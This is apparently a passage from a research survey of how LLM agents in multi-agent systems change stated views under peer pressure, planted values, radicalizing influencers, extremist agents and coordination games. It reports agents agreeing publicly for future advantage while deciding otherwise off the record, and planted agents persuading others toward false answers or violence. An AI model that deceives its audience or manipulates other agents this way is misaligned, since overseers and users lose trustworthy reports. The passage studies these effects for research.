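A default view can also make some opinions seem harder to change than others. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) reminded agents of their previous yes-or-no answer, told them what percentage of their peers had answered differently and asked for a final answer. The peers gave no arguments. Agents rarely changed their answers under light pressure, but the rate of switching rose sharply once disagreement passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, whereas GPT-4o-mini switched even when a minority did.

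The thresholds depended on the direction of the change. Agents that endorsed a core value resisted peers who rejected it, but agents that rejected the value readily adopted it. The pattern was reversed for some other constructs, such as attitudes. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert interpret this as two hierarchies of mental commitment, one for each direction of persuasion.

A simpler explanation is that the model already leans toward one answer. Let $s$ be 1 if the agent's previous answer was yes and −1 if it was no, and let $q$ be the share of peers who disagree with it. The peers' average answer is then $s(1-2q)$. Suppose the agent follows the rule

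$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = b + c\,s + k\,s\,(1-2q),$$

where $b$ is the model's default leaning toward yes, $c$ its attachment to its previous answer and $k$ the weight it gives to its peers. The agent is equally likely to give either answer when

$$q_{\text{yes}\to\text{no}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c+b}{2k}, \qquad q_{\text{no}\to\text{yes}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c-b}{2k}.$$

With $b = 1$, $c = 1$ and $k = 5$, the agent switches from yes to no when 70% of its peers disagree, but from no to yes when only 50% do. Its attachment to its current answer and its sensitivity to peers are the same in both cases, so the entire difference comes from the default. The reversed pattern would follow if the model leaned toward no on the questions about attitudes. One of the study's questions asks whether the agent's feeling toward green energy is positive "because of its financial benefits",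 and a model could well lean toward no on that question while still valuing green energy.

The rule also suggests another interpretation of GPT-4o-mini's low threshold. If a minority can move the model in both directions, then $c$ must be negative, and the model shows reconsideration instability, meaning that it tends to abandon its previous answer even when its peers are evenly split. Researchers could estimate $b$ by asking the question with no previous answer and no peers, and $c$ by asking it with the previous answer but no peers.

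Agents that share a default can also appear to spread it to one another. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) measured how much three copies of a model shifted one another's preferred reasoning strategies and found more "contagion" with neutral prompts than with prompts that assigned different preferences.

### Measuring the effect of planted values

Persuasion is easier to recognize when agents move away from their default view. Researchers can try to cause this by planting agents that promote a chosen view. Unlike planted factual falsehoods, which a later section covers, planted values have no correct answer that an agent might return to.

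*ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) uses the most detailed method. It covers 56 values from the Schwartz Value Survey, a psychological questionnaire, including equality, curiosity and preserving one's public image. The researchers generated ten yes-or-no questions for each value, seven where yes endorses the value and three where yes rejects it. Agents answer in at most 50 words, and a separate language model scores each answer from 0 (a clear no) to 10 (a clear yes). An agent's score for a value is the average of all ten scores, after reversing those for the three negative questions.

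They then plant the influence. The agent under test reads answers from five other agents, some of which have instructions to embrace or reject the value as strongly as possible. The researchers vary the number and direction of the planted answers. They plot the tested agent's score $y$ against the average score of the five answers it read, $\bar{x}$, and fit a straight line:

$$y = \beta\,\bar{x} + c.$$

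The slope $\beta$ measures the agent's susceptibility. If $\beta = 0.4$ and $c = 4.8$, the agent scores 8 when its peers average 8 and 6 when they average 3, so a five-point drop in the peers' average lowers the agent's score by two points. If $\beta$ were 0, the peers' average would have no effect, and if it were 1, the agent's score would change by the same amount as the average.

The table gives the average slope over the 56 values.

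| Model | Average slope |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.32 |

Slopes differ at least as much between values as between models. For Qwen3-8B, three values chosen to represent high, medium and low susceptibility had slopes of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28. Widely shared values such as true friendship and self-discipline were hard to shift, while preserving one's public image and being influential were easy to shift. Agents also responded more to varied answers than to near-identical ones with the same average score.

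The fitted line contains a default view as well. If $\beta$ is below 1, it can be rewritten as

$$y = \beta\,\bar{x} + (1-\beta)\,b, \qquad b = \frac{c}{1-\beta}.$$

In the example, $b = 4.8/0.6 = 8$, so the agent would repeat its peers' average only if that average were 8. A higher average would pull its answer above 8 and a lower one would pull it below, but in both cases its answer would be closer to 8 than the average was. An agent can therefore have a default view and still be influenced by its peers, and the slope alone doesn't show where the agents would settle. Liu and colleagues compare only the slopes, although the intercepts could show which way each model tends to pull a discussion.

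To measure how far a planted value travels, they use a second quantity called system susceptibility:

$$SS = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{v \in O}\frac{|y_v^{\text{planted}} - y_v^{\text{base}}|}{\Delta}.$$

$O$ is the set of agents that give the final answers, $|O|$ is their number, and the two scores are agent $v$'s scores with and without the planted influence. $\Delta$ is the distance between the normal score of the agent where the influence enters and the extreme score that the planted instructions are meant to produce. If that agent normally scores 7 and the instructions are meant to produce a 0, then $\Delta = 7$. If only one agent gives a final answer and its score drops from 7 to 5.6, the system susceptibility is 1.4/7 = 0.2.

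The slope predicts how quickly an influence fades. Suppose agents work in layers and each agent reads all the answers from the layer before. If planted answers move the first layer by 5 points, each later layer multiplies that shift by the slope, $\beta$. After three more layers, about 4.7 points would remain with a slope of 0.98, 1.0 with a slope of 0.59 and 0.1 with a slope of 0.28. In experiments with layers of five agents, the influence likewise faded slowly when the slope was high and quickly when it was low. A planted influence had more effect if it entered through a central agent whose answers reached many others, and less if the agent it entered through also read many unaffected messages.

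In a more realistic test, one agent planned a text, a second drafted it and a third revised it. Only the planner was instructed to favor a value, but that value carried through to the final version almost undiminished. This is a practical concern for people who build such systems, but it is weaker evidence that the agents' values changed, since drafters and revisers are supposed to carry out the plan.

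Even a steep slope doesn't show that an agent's preference has changed in a lasting way. The tested agent states no view of its own before it reads the other agents' answers. Its prompt tells it to examine those answers and give an "updated answer", so a model that summarizes what it has read would also have a steep slope. Instructions to give other agents' views more weight generally made the slopes steeper, as one would expect if the slopes partly measure obedience to the prompt. The slope compares an agent's answers in different contexts. The researchers didn't remove the peers' answers and ask again in a new context, so the results can't show whether any change persisted. Liu and colleagues describe their scores as measures of expressed values and make no claim about what the model represents internally.

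### One agent that tries to radicalize another

A planted agent can have a longer conversation with its target and adapt its arguments. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) created 3,309 personas from the answers of participants in a US survey and assigned them to agents running on Llama-3.1-8B. A second agent, the influencer, first found out what its target considered important. It then spent 30 turns either reinforcing that belief, which the researchers call resonance, or promoting a belief the target considered unimportant, such as that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. In the controls, the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally.

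Every five turns, the researchers questioned the target outside the conversation. They asked how important the belief was, how the target felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would devote to the belief, and whether it would support violent protest or go to war for it. Both approaches raised all six measures above the controls, though support for violent protest rose only slightly when the belief had been unimportant. Resonance had the larger effect throughout. The controls also discussed the belief, so discussion alone can't explain the difference.

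The gap between resonance and persuasion was already present at the start of the conversation. Seckin and colleagues suggest that the targets cared more about the important belief to begin with. But they had subtracted the matching control from each condition, which should remove any initial difference of that kind. The early gap may instead come from what the influencer said in its first few messages.

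The researchers asked about two other beliefs after resonance to check whether the agents had merely become more agreeable or drifted toward higher numbers. Ratings of a related belief rose along with those of the important one, while ratings of the unimportant belief stayed low. This makes a general rise in ratings unlikely, but it doesn't rule out role-play, since an agent writing as a passionate character would also be passionate about related matters.

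The content of the beliefs suggests that the agents may have been role-playing. The targets' important beliefs included "Retirement enhances quality of life" and the view that time outdoors improves health. An agent that becomes more willing to go to war over such beliefs is probably playing along with a conversation that has turned dramatic, even if its answers are systematic. Rewording the war question also changed the results, apparently because it prompted some agents to drop the persona and reply that they were neutral AI systems. Removing such replies didn't change the main findings, and two other models gave similar results.

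### A few extremists among a hundred agents

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, planted extremists in simulated populations of 104 agents, each connected to six others on average. In an election scenario, five extremists, instructed never to change their position, supported an outsider candidate and spread claims of election fraud. The other 99 agents had ordinary personas, wrote a diary entry after each round and rated six statements about voting, protest and similar topics from 1 to 7. The table shows how far the ordinary agents' average rating had moved toward the extremists' ratings after each round.

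| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.79 | 2.72 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.78 | 2.83 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 2.82 | 2.80 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.46 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

In a financial crisis scenario, the number of extremists hardly affected how far ordinary agents moved. They shifted by 2.79 points on a seven-point scale with one extremist, 2.80 with five and 2.76 with ten, all very large changes. A single extremist may be enough to produce the full effect, but the figures would look the same if the agents were mostly reacting to the description of the crisis or to one another.

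A population that interacted without extremists would help distinguish these possibilities, but Chen and colleagues included such a population only in a fourth scenario, a repeated game. In the opinion scenarios, they compared the final ratings with a single survey taken before any interaction. In the election scenario, the starting ratings were the same for all four models, so they can't have been each model's own answers. Some of the movement in round 1 may therefore be the difference between those ratings and the answers the model would have given for the same personas without hearing from anyone.

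The direction of the shift is evidence that the extremists influenced the population. In an epidemic scenario with anti-vaccine extremists, the population's average willingness to be vaccinated fell from 5.3 to about 2.3, and its willingness to share health misinformation rose from 1.8 to about 5.4. Few models are likely to express such views by default, so drift toward a model's default views is a poor explanation. However, these agents had personas, so the shift may instead reflect a model's prediction of how ordinary people would behave in a society full of alarming rumors.

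Claude's agents moved nearly as far as the others in round 1 but had lost 70% of that movement by round 5, with the largest drop in round 2. Chen and colleagues found no refusals or disclaimers in any run, so safety guardrails don't seem to be the reason. Writing a diary may have brought the agents back to their personas, or a default view may have returned once the first messages had lost their influence. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

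Claude would have looked almost as susceptible as the other three models if the experiment had ended after one round. The runs with those models stopped after round 2 because the researchers ended a run once ratings changed by less than 0.15 points on average between rounds, so it is unknown whether their agents would have reverted later.

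## Experiments on coordination games: changed strategies and changed preferences

In a game, an agent's points depend on other agents' choices as well as its own, so it can have good reason to choose differently even when it wants the same things as before. In the stag hunt, two hunters decide separately whether to hunt a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, each gets 4 points. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0, and a hare is always worth 3. An agent that expects its partner to choose the stag with probability $p$ can expect $4p$ points from the stag, which beats the hare only if $p$ is above 0.75. If earlier rounds raise $p$ from 0.6 to 0.8, the expected value of the stag rises from 2.4 to 3.2, and the agent should switch to the stag even though its preferences over the outcomes haven't changed.

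A change of preference could cause the same switch. Suppose the agent still thinks its partner will hunt the stag with probability 0.6, but now values each of its partner's points half as much as one of its own. If the partner hunts the stag, joining in gives each of them 4 points, which is worth 4 + 2 = 6 to the agent. If the partner hunts a hare, the partner gets 3 points whatever the agent does. The stag is now the better choice whenever $6p > 3$, which holds at $p = 0.6$.

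A researcher can distinguish a changed strategy from a changed preference by giving the agent a choice whose outcome doesn't depend on what its partner does. In the table, the agent also chooses either 3 points for itself and none for its partner, or 2.5 points for each.

| Agent | Expects the stag with probability | Choice in the hunt | Choice made alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.6 | Hare | 3 and 0 |
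| With a new expectation | 0.8 | Stag | 3 and 0 |
| With a new preference | 0.6 | Stag | 2.5 each |

### The naming game

In the naming game, a population can agree on a word although each agent only ever tries to match one partner at a time. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used populations of 24 agents and these rules:

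1. The software draws two agents at random.
2. Each agent picks a name from the same list of letters without seeing the other's choice. The order of the list is random for each agent.
3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's memory records both names, the result and its score. It holds the last five interactions.
5. The software draws another pair.

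The instructions tell each agent to maximize its own points and don't mention a wider population. Suppose there are only two names, Q and M, and an agent expects its partner to say M with probability $p$. Saying M earns $100p - 50(1-p)$ points on average, and saying Q earns $100(1-p) - 50p$. M earns more when $p$ is above 0.5, so an agent can switch from Q to M without liking either letter.

With ten letters to choose from, populations of all four models tested each settled on one letter. They settled on some letters much more often than others, and agents' first choices didn't always predict which. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no detectable preference when their memory was empty, yet their populations still favored particular letters.

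Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the source of this bias in Llama-3.1-70B, in games where the only names were Q and M. With an empty memory, the model chose M 50.8% of the time, indistinguishable from half. After one interaction, agents nearly always repeated a name that had matched and switched after a mismatch, so M's share stayed close to half. By the third interaction, it had reached 56.3%. Among agents that had failed to match twice, those that had said M and then Q chose M next 84.8% of the time, while those that had said Q and then M chose Q only 45.1% of the time. These two figures would have been equal if the model had treated the letters alike.

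Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that collective bias can emerge from interaction among agents that are individually unbiased. The agents were unbiased in their first choices, but the model already responded asymmetrically to certain histories. Interaction produced those histories and so exposed a bias that the test with an empty memory couldn't detect. This could happen without any agent gaining a new preference.

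The researchers also added committed agents, which always said the other name, to populations that had already settled on one. The share needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. The 2% came from Llama-3-70B, where a single committed agent among 48 could switch the population from Q to M. Expectations about what partners will say don't explain this alone. These agents remembered three interactions, and one that recalls one partner saying M and two saying Q should still say Q. M would be the better choice only if saying it were worth more than 50 points in itself, which is half the reward for a match. A quirk in how the model processes its history seems more likely than such a strong preference for a letter.

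### How group size changes the outcome

Three of the same researchers extended the game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026). They used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model) and eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "her" and "his". In this game an agent's choice depends only on its memory, and with two words and a memory of five interactions, only 1,365 memories are possible. The researchers therefore recorded each model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory. Their simulated agents looked up these probabilities instead of running the model at every move, which made populations of 10,000 or more feasible.

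In groups of 24, interaction amplified some individual leanings, created new ones, and reversed others. Agents with a mild leaning toward "Mexican" over "American" agreed on "Mexican" more often than their first choices would suggest. Agents with no initial leaning between "White" and "African" tended to settle on "African". Llama agents with an empty memory favored "straight" over "gay", but their groups usually settled on "gay". The direction could also depend on the model. Agents of all four models had nearly the same initial leaning between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations converged on "his".

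Larger groups had more predictable outcomes. The table shows how often GPT-4o populations that reached agreement on "White" or "African" chose "African".

| Number of agents | Agreed on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

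To explain this, Flint and colleagues used a mean-field model, which describes an infinitely large population by the share of agents in each memory state. If $x_k$ is the share with memory $k$, then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_i\sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j).$$

The first term covers agents that leave state $k$ because an interaction has changed their memory, and the second covers agents that enter it. Pairs with memories $i$ and $j$ meet in proportion to $x_i x_j$, and $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that the agent with memory $i$ has memory $k$ afterward. The model's word probabilities determine $P_k$, so the equation needs no assumption about how agents reason.

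Complete agreement on either word is a fixed point, where the shares no longer change. A fixed point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. For most models and word pairs, the favored word's fixed point was stable, and sometimes the other word's was too. When both are stable, the starting point determines which one the population reaches. In a very large population, chance events average out, so every run that starts with empty memories follows the same path to the same word. For Llama with "less" and "more", neither fixed point was stable, and large populations never agreed.

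A small group often settles on whichever word gets an early lead, which depends mostly on the choices agents make with an empty memory. A large group stays in a mixed state longer, so agents' responses to mixed histories have more influence. This probably explains why Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" occurred only in groups of six or more. Agents favored one word when their memory was empty and another when their history was mixed, and the second preference prevailed once the group was large enough.

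A researcher who asked a Llama agent for a word before and after such a game could easily record the reversal as preference drift. But the table of 1,365 probabilities stayed the same, and only the agent's memory changed. The memory might still count as part of the agent if it influenced unrelated answers, but the experiment tested only the next move in the game, where matching earns points. Flint and colleagues also asked the model to predict, as an outside observer, what "Player 1" would choose, to avoid triggering its safety training. The chosen word is therefore a prediction about a player who wants points, which is weak evidence of what the model itself prefers.

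### Agreement without rewards

Agents can also reach agreement when it earns them nothing. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) tested ten models. Half the agents in each group started with the label "k" and half with "z". At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the other agents' labels and had to state which one it wanted to support. It had no memory and couldn't see its own current label. The software swapped the labels' meanings at random so that a model's bias toward one letter would cancel out.

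For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1+\tanh(\beta m)\big],$$

where $m$ is the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. The researchers call $\beta$ the majority force. If 75% of the others support an option, an agent chooses it 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 95% of the time with $\beta = 3$.

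When the majority force $\beta$ is below 1, random choices break up any majority. To reach full agreement within a reasonable time, a group needs $\beta$ above about half the natural logarithm of its size. This threshold is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models $\beta$ fell as groups grew, so each had a size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. That limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's $\beta$ was still above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

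These limits are rough. The measured time to agreement among 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run, and all ten models date from 2024 or earlier. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the task also had no correct answer, reward or practical consequence. The experiment is even weaker evidence about preference change, because the agents had no preference to give up. An agent that supports "k" at one step and "z" at a later one was shown a different list each time and has no memory of either.

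De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the meaningless labels with 100 pairs of opinions, such as "globalism" and "nationalism", and tested nine models. They added one term to the formula:

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1+\tanh\big(\beta(m+h)\big)\big].$$

Here $h$ is the model's own leaning. Because it stays the same whatever the majority thinks, the formula separates what an agent favors from how strongly it follows others.

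Suppose $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.1$. When the other agents are evenly split, an agent chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. A large population of such agents can still settle into either of two stable states. In one, about 99% support the first opinion. In the other, about 97% support the second, even though every agent leans slightly toward the first. If $h$ rises above 0.27, the second state disappears and the population always settles into the state that favors the first opinion.

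Groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly split. When 90% of the agents started out favoring biological sex classification, the group kept that position in virtually every run. The researchers could also switch a group's position by adding 35 agents that never changed their opinion, and the group kept its new position after they removed these agents. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 such agents had only a temporary effect.

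A fixed $\beta$ and $h$ predict this behavior, even though it looks like a lasting change in preference, and the agents have no memory in which a new preference could persist. The group stays where it is because each agent keeps seeing the majority that the others form. De Marzo and colleagues note that agents behave as before when questioned alone. They call such a group misaligned because it holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach if it started evenly split, whether or not people would approve of that opinion.

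### Whether cooperation spreads or decays

Replacing agents can also change how a population behaves. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studies this with a donor game. Twelve agents each start with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, agents meet in pairs, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give up. The other receives twice that amount. Donors see how the recipient treated an earlier partner, so being generous can lead later donors to give more. After the last round, the richer half survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

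Over ten generations, donations rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents, while Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement. Each result came from only five runs. Cooperation failed to develop in the two Claude runs with the lowest initial average donations, 44% and 47%. The other three started at 50% to 54%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum level of initial generosity to avoid ending in mutual selfishness.

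The rise in donations doesn't show that agents came to care more about others. The instructions told every agent to maximize its own units, and giving can serve that goal when donors reward generous partners. Replacement could also have raised donations, either because generous agents survived more often or because Claude tends to write more generous strategies whenever it revises another agent's. Vallinder and Hughes saw signs of both but couldn't separate them.

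*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) used a control that can separate them. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, which differed only in their instructions, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for each token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the software replaced it with a new agent, whose instructions were rewritten from a successful agent's. In the neutral control condition, the software removed two agents at random each round and copied the instructions of randomly chosen ones. Each condition had ten runs.

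| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Selection clearly caused the collapse in accuracy under the token charge, because accuracy rose in the neutral condition, which had no selection. Its role in the rise under fines is less certain. Accuracy rose by 57 points with fines and by 29 in the neutral condition, so rewriting alone could account for about half the gain, although the neutral rise wasn't statistically significant.

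None of these agents knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered an earlier round, so none could have adapted its strategy. A survey of the population at the start and the end would still show a large change in behavior. A study has to follow the same agents over time to distinguish drift within agents from turnover in the population.

More recent work finds that cooperation often decays in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for three games, with instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. The models then turned each strategy into a fixed computer program. In a simulated population of 512 users, those with lower payoffs tended to copy the model and attitude of those who earned more. In larger groups, selfish programs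 came to dominate and total payoffs were low.

In one of the games, players have less incentive to contribute in larger groups. Each contribution to a common fund doubles in value and the group splits the result equally, so a contributor gets back half of what it gives in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. The programs can respond to other players' moves but can't change their goals. The loss of cooperation comes entirely from users switching to different programs.

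### Estimating preferences from choices

To find a change of preference within an agent, researchers have to estimate its preferences separately from its expectations and mistakes. Abels and colleagues, whose comparison of preference tests with three games came up earlier, built a model of choice for this purpose. It assumes that an agent values an outcome by

$$U = \theta_m(1-\theta_a)\,X + \theta_m\theta_a\,Y + \theta_{env}\,E - \theta_{eq}\,|X-Y|,$$

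up to a constant scale. $X$ is the agent's own payoff, $Y$ is its partner's and $E$ is the effect on the environment. The weights $\theta_m$, $\theta_{eq}$ and $\theta_{env}$ measure how much the agent cares about money, inequality and the environment, and $\theta_a$ is the share of its concern for money that goes to the partner.

The partners in these games are programs whose rules the agent knows, so experimenters can distinguish altruism from a response to the partner's rules. Suppose each token an agent contributes to a joint fund returns 0.4 tokens to itself and 0.8 to its partner. The agent loses 0.6 tokens and its partner gains 0.8, so in a single round the agent should contribute only if $\theta_a$ is above 0.43. But if the partner copies the agent's previous move, contributing a token now earns the agent 0.8 tokens in the next round. A selfish agent should then contribute in every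 round except the last. An altruist would also contribute in the last round and with a partner whose moves never change.

The fitted model separates two kinds of mistake by the patterns they leave in the choices. A lapse rate covers random choices that happen equally often regardless of the stakes, and a precision parameter covers errors that become rarer as the better option's advantage grows. Other parameters allow for a habit of repeating the last move, giving less weight to later rounds, and planning only one round ahead. The researchers estimated all of these together with the preference weights, using 500 scenarios per game and repeating 100 of them ten times to measure how much the choices varied.

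Without a persona, the three models tested (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) gave roughly equal weight to their own money and their partner's in standard preference tests. In the games, $\theta_a$ was close to zero. Poor planning can't fully explain the gap, because in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan, the models also earned more for themselves than the tests predicted. Estimating the preferences and the sources of error together predicted unseen choices better than assuming perfect play.

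The estimates still depend on the game. Agents instructed to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.98 in one game, 0.88 in another and 0.42 in the third. A researcher who used different games before and after a discussion could mistake this difference for drift. Abels and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a unique separation. For instance, limited planning and indifference to others can both explain a low contribution. If an agent doesn't know its partner's rule, its wrong expectations can also distort the preference estimates.

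Abels and colleagues started every game in a fresh context and didn't look for drift. Researchers could adapt their method to do so by estimating an agent's weights before and after it interacts with other agents. Both estimates would have to use the same games and scripted partners. If the agent has only learned to expect more cooperation from others, its weights should stay the same, since it knows what the scripted partners will do. A lasting rise in $\theta_a$ that did not appear in a no-interaction control would be evidence that interaction had changed the agent's preferences.

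None of the coordination and cooperation experiments made such a comparison, and their results can be explained without any change of preference. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" comes closest to showing one, because the agent's own choices change direction during the game. A simple test would be to keep the agent's memory of the game but announce that matching no longer earns points. If the agent then went back to "straight", it had probably been saying "gay" only to match its partners. If it kept saying "gay", it might have acquired a preference, or it might just be repeating a word that appears often in its memory. Asking it to choose between the two words in an unrelated task would help distinguish these explanations.

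## What agents say in public, answer in private and represent internally

An agent that matches its partners in a game may do so only to earn points. Agreement earns no points in an ordinary discussion, but going along with the others can still have advantages. Social psychologists call going along for such reasons compliance, and distinguish it from private acceptance, in which the person's own view changes too. According to the summary of research on people in *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), majorities mainly produce compliance, while minorities change private judgments more than public behavior.

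To distinguish the two in AI agents, researchers use a private probe, a separate call with the same context and usually a promise that the group won't see the reply. If the public and private answers differ by more than random variation, the cause must be a difference between the two requests, which includes how they describe the agent's audience.

### Agreement that shrinks in private

In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) ran 750 debates between pairs of agents, using ten models. The agents had to decide whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript, and their roles gave them reasons to disagree. In each of five rounds, both agents gave an off-the-record decision and then a public one. The prompts never told them to agree, persuade or win.

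In some debates, the prompts gave the first agent a reason to please the second, such as a past favor or a coming evaluation. In others, they gave it a reason to stick to its own role, and the baseline prompts gave neither. The first agent's public and off-the-record decisions differed in 2.8% of baseline turns, 0.5% of turns when it had a reason to stick to its role and 39.9% when it had a reason to please the second agent. The first two figures show that a promise of confidentiality doesn't change the answers by itself.

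The table covers the debates in which agreement promised the first agent a future advantage.

| Model | Agreed in public | Agreed off the record | Decisions differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.3% | 6.7% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 77.3% | 6.7% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| GLM-5 | 78.7% | 25.3% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.7% | 26.7% | 21.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.3% | 21.3% | 12.0% |
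| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.0% | 26.7% | 9.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 33.3% | 26.7% | 9.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 33.3% | 25.3% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |

Averaged over the ten models, public agreement rose from about 2% in the baseline to 53%. Off-the-record agreement rose from about 3% to 23%, so roughly two fifths of the public shift also appeared in private and isn't compliance. Many of the private figures are at or just below a third, which one of the three scenarios could produce on its own.

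The last column can therefore mislead. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's public and private decisions never differed, but the model was still affected, since it agreed with its partner a third of the time in both channels. DeepSeek V3.2's decisions differed in 16 of 75 turns, and the published rates imply that in 14 of those it agreed with its partner only in private, which is the opposite of compliance.

Some off-the-record replies gave a reason for the public decision. In the promotion scenario, one agent wrote that it had sided with the committee partly to honor its sponsor's influence, although the evidence for the promotion was still insufficient. The agent could have withheld this view in public, but it could also have written both replies as parts of a story about office politics, because the prompt describes a powerful sponsor and then offers a confidential channel.

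*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports higher rates of public conformity, but its design reveals less about private views. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 of 20 agents received an opinion against a policy and the other four received an opinion for it. Across eight models, 64% (GPT-4o-mini) to 94% (Kimi-K2.7) of the opponents' public statements did not oppose the policy.

The instructions assigned the models these private opinions. The instructions also told opponents that most people seemed to support the policy and gave them the goal "Share your thoughts while fitting in." When YS removed both the goal and the description of other people's support, conformity ranged from 52% to 92% across models. The removal lowered conformity from 92% to 52% for Llama 3.3 70B, barely changed it for Kimi-K2.7 and raised it from 79% to 89% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

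YS concludes that conformity emerges from the interaction. But YS describes removing only those two parts, so the prompts presumably still labeled the opinion "private" and described who had endorsed the policy. YS also had no condition in which opponents made a public statement before hearing from anyone, so it is unclear how much the interaction contributed.

The result also depends on the scoring. A program searched each statement for words such as "harmful" or "reasonable", and neutral statements counted as conforming. Some of the assigned opinions were mild. In a scenario about phasing out gas leaf blowers, opponents thought the goal was understandable but the timeline too fast, and an agent that said both could easily count as conforming. In a check on GPT-4o-mini, human raters found more conformity than the program did (70% against 58%), so the keywords themselves probably don't inflate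 the result.

A more basic problem is that YS asked for private opinions only before the discussion, so it can't show whether agents that conformed kept their opinion or gave it up. It does show that the discussion misled agents about what the group privately thought. Afterward, YS asked agents running on three of the models what share of members privately opposed the policy. Their average estimates ranged from 42% to 66%, but the true figure was 80%.

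### A false answer that stays out of the discussion

Huang and colleagues found a gap in the other direction. For 16 rounds, ten agents discussed a factual question such as who wrote *The Kraken Wakes* (John Wyndham), while one or three planted agents kept arguing for a plausible false answer, such as Muriel Spark. The researchers used six models and 143 questions to which the models almost never gave the false answer on their own. After every round, each ordinary agent answered the question in a private call.

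Without planted agents, 0.6% of ordinary agents ended with the false answer, compared with 44.8% with one planted agent and 60.5% with three. In the runs with three planted agents, ordinary agents that had heard the claim gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in public in only 19.7% of turns.

Agents rarely contradicted in public what they answered in private. When they gave the false answer in private, they publicly endorsed it 34.3% of the time, ignored it 36.6%, hedged 21.2% and rejected it 7.4%. In one discussion of where Jan van de Cappelle was born, an agent called Grace answered "Orchies" in private both before and after her turn. In the chat, she only wondered why so many members had come across Amsterdam, the correct answer.

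Part of the gap could arise because agents must answer in the private call but not in the chat. Huang and colleagues reply that agents who gave the true answer in private rejected the false claim in 61.9% of their turns, so the chat gave agents enough opportunity to take sides. This only partly answers the objection, because agents who agree with a claim may have less reason to say so than agents who disagree. A public vote on the same question would have matched the private call more closely.

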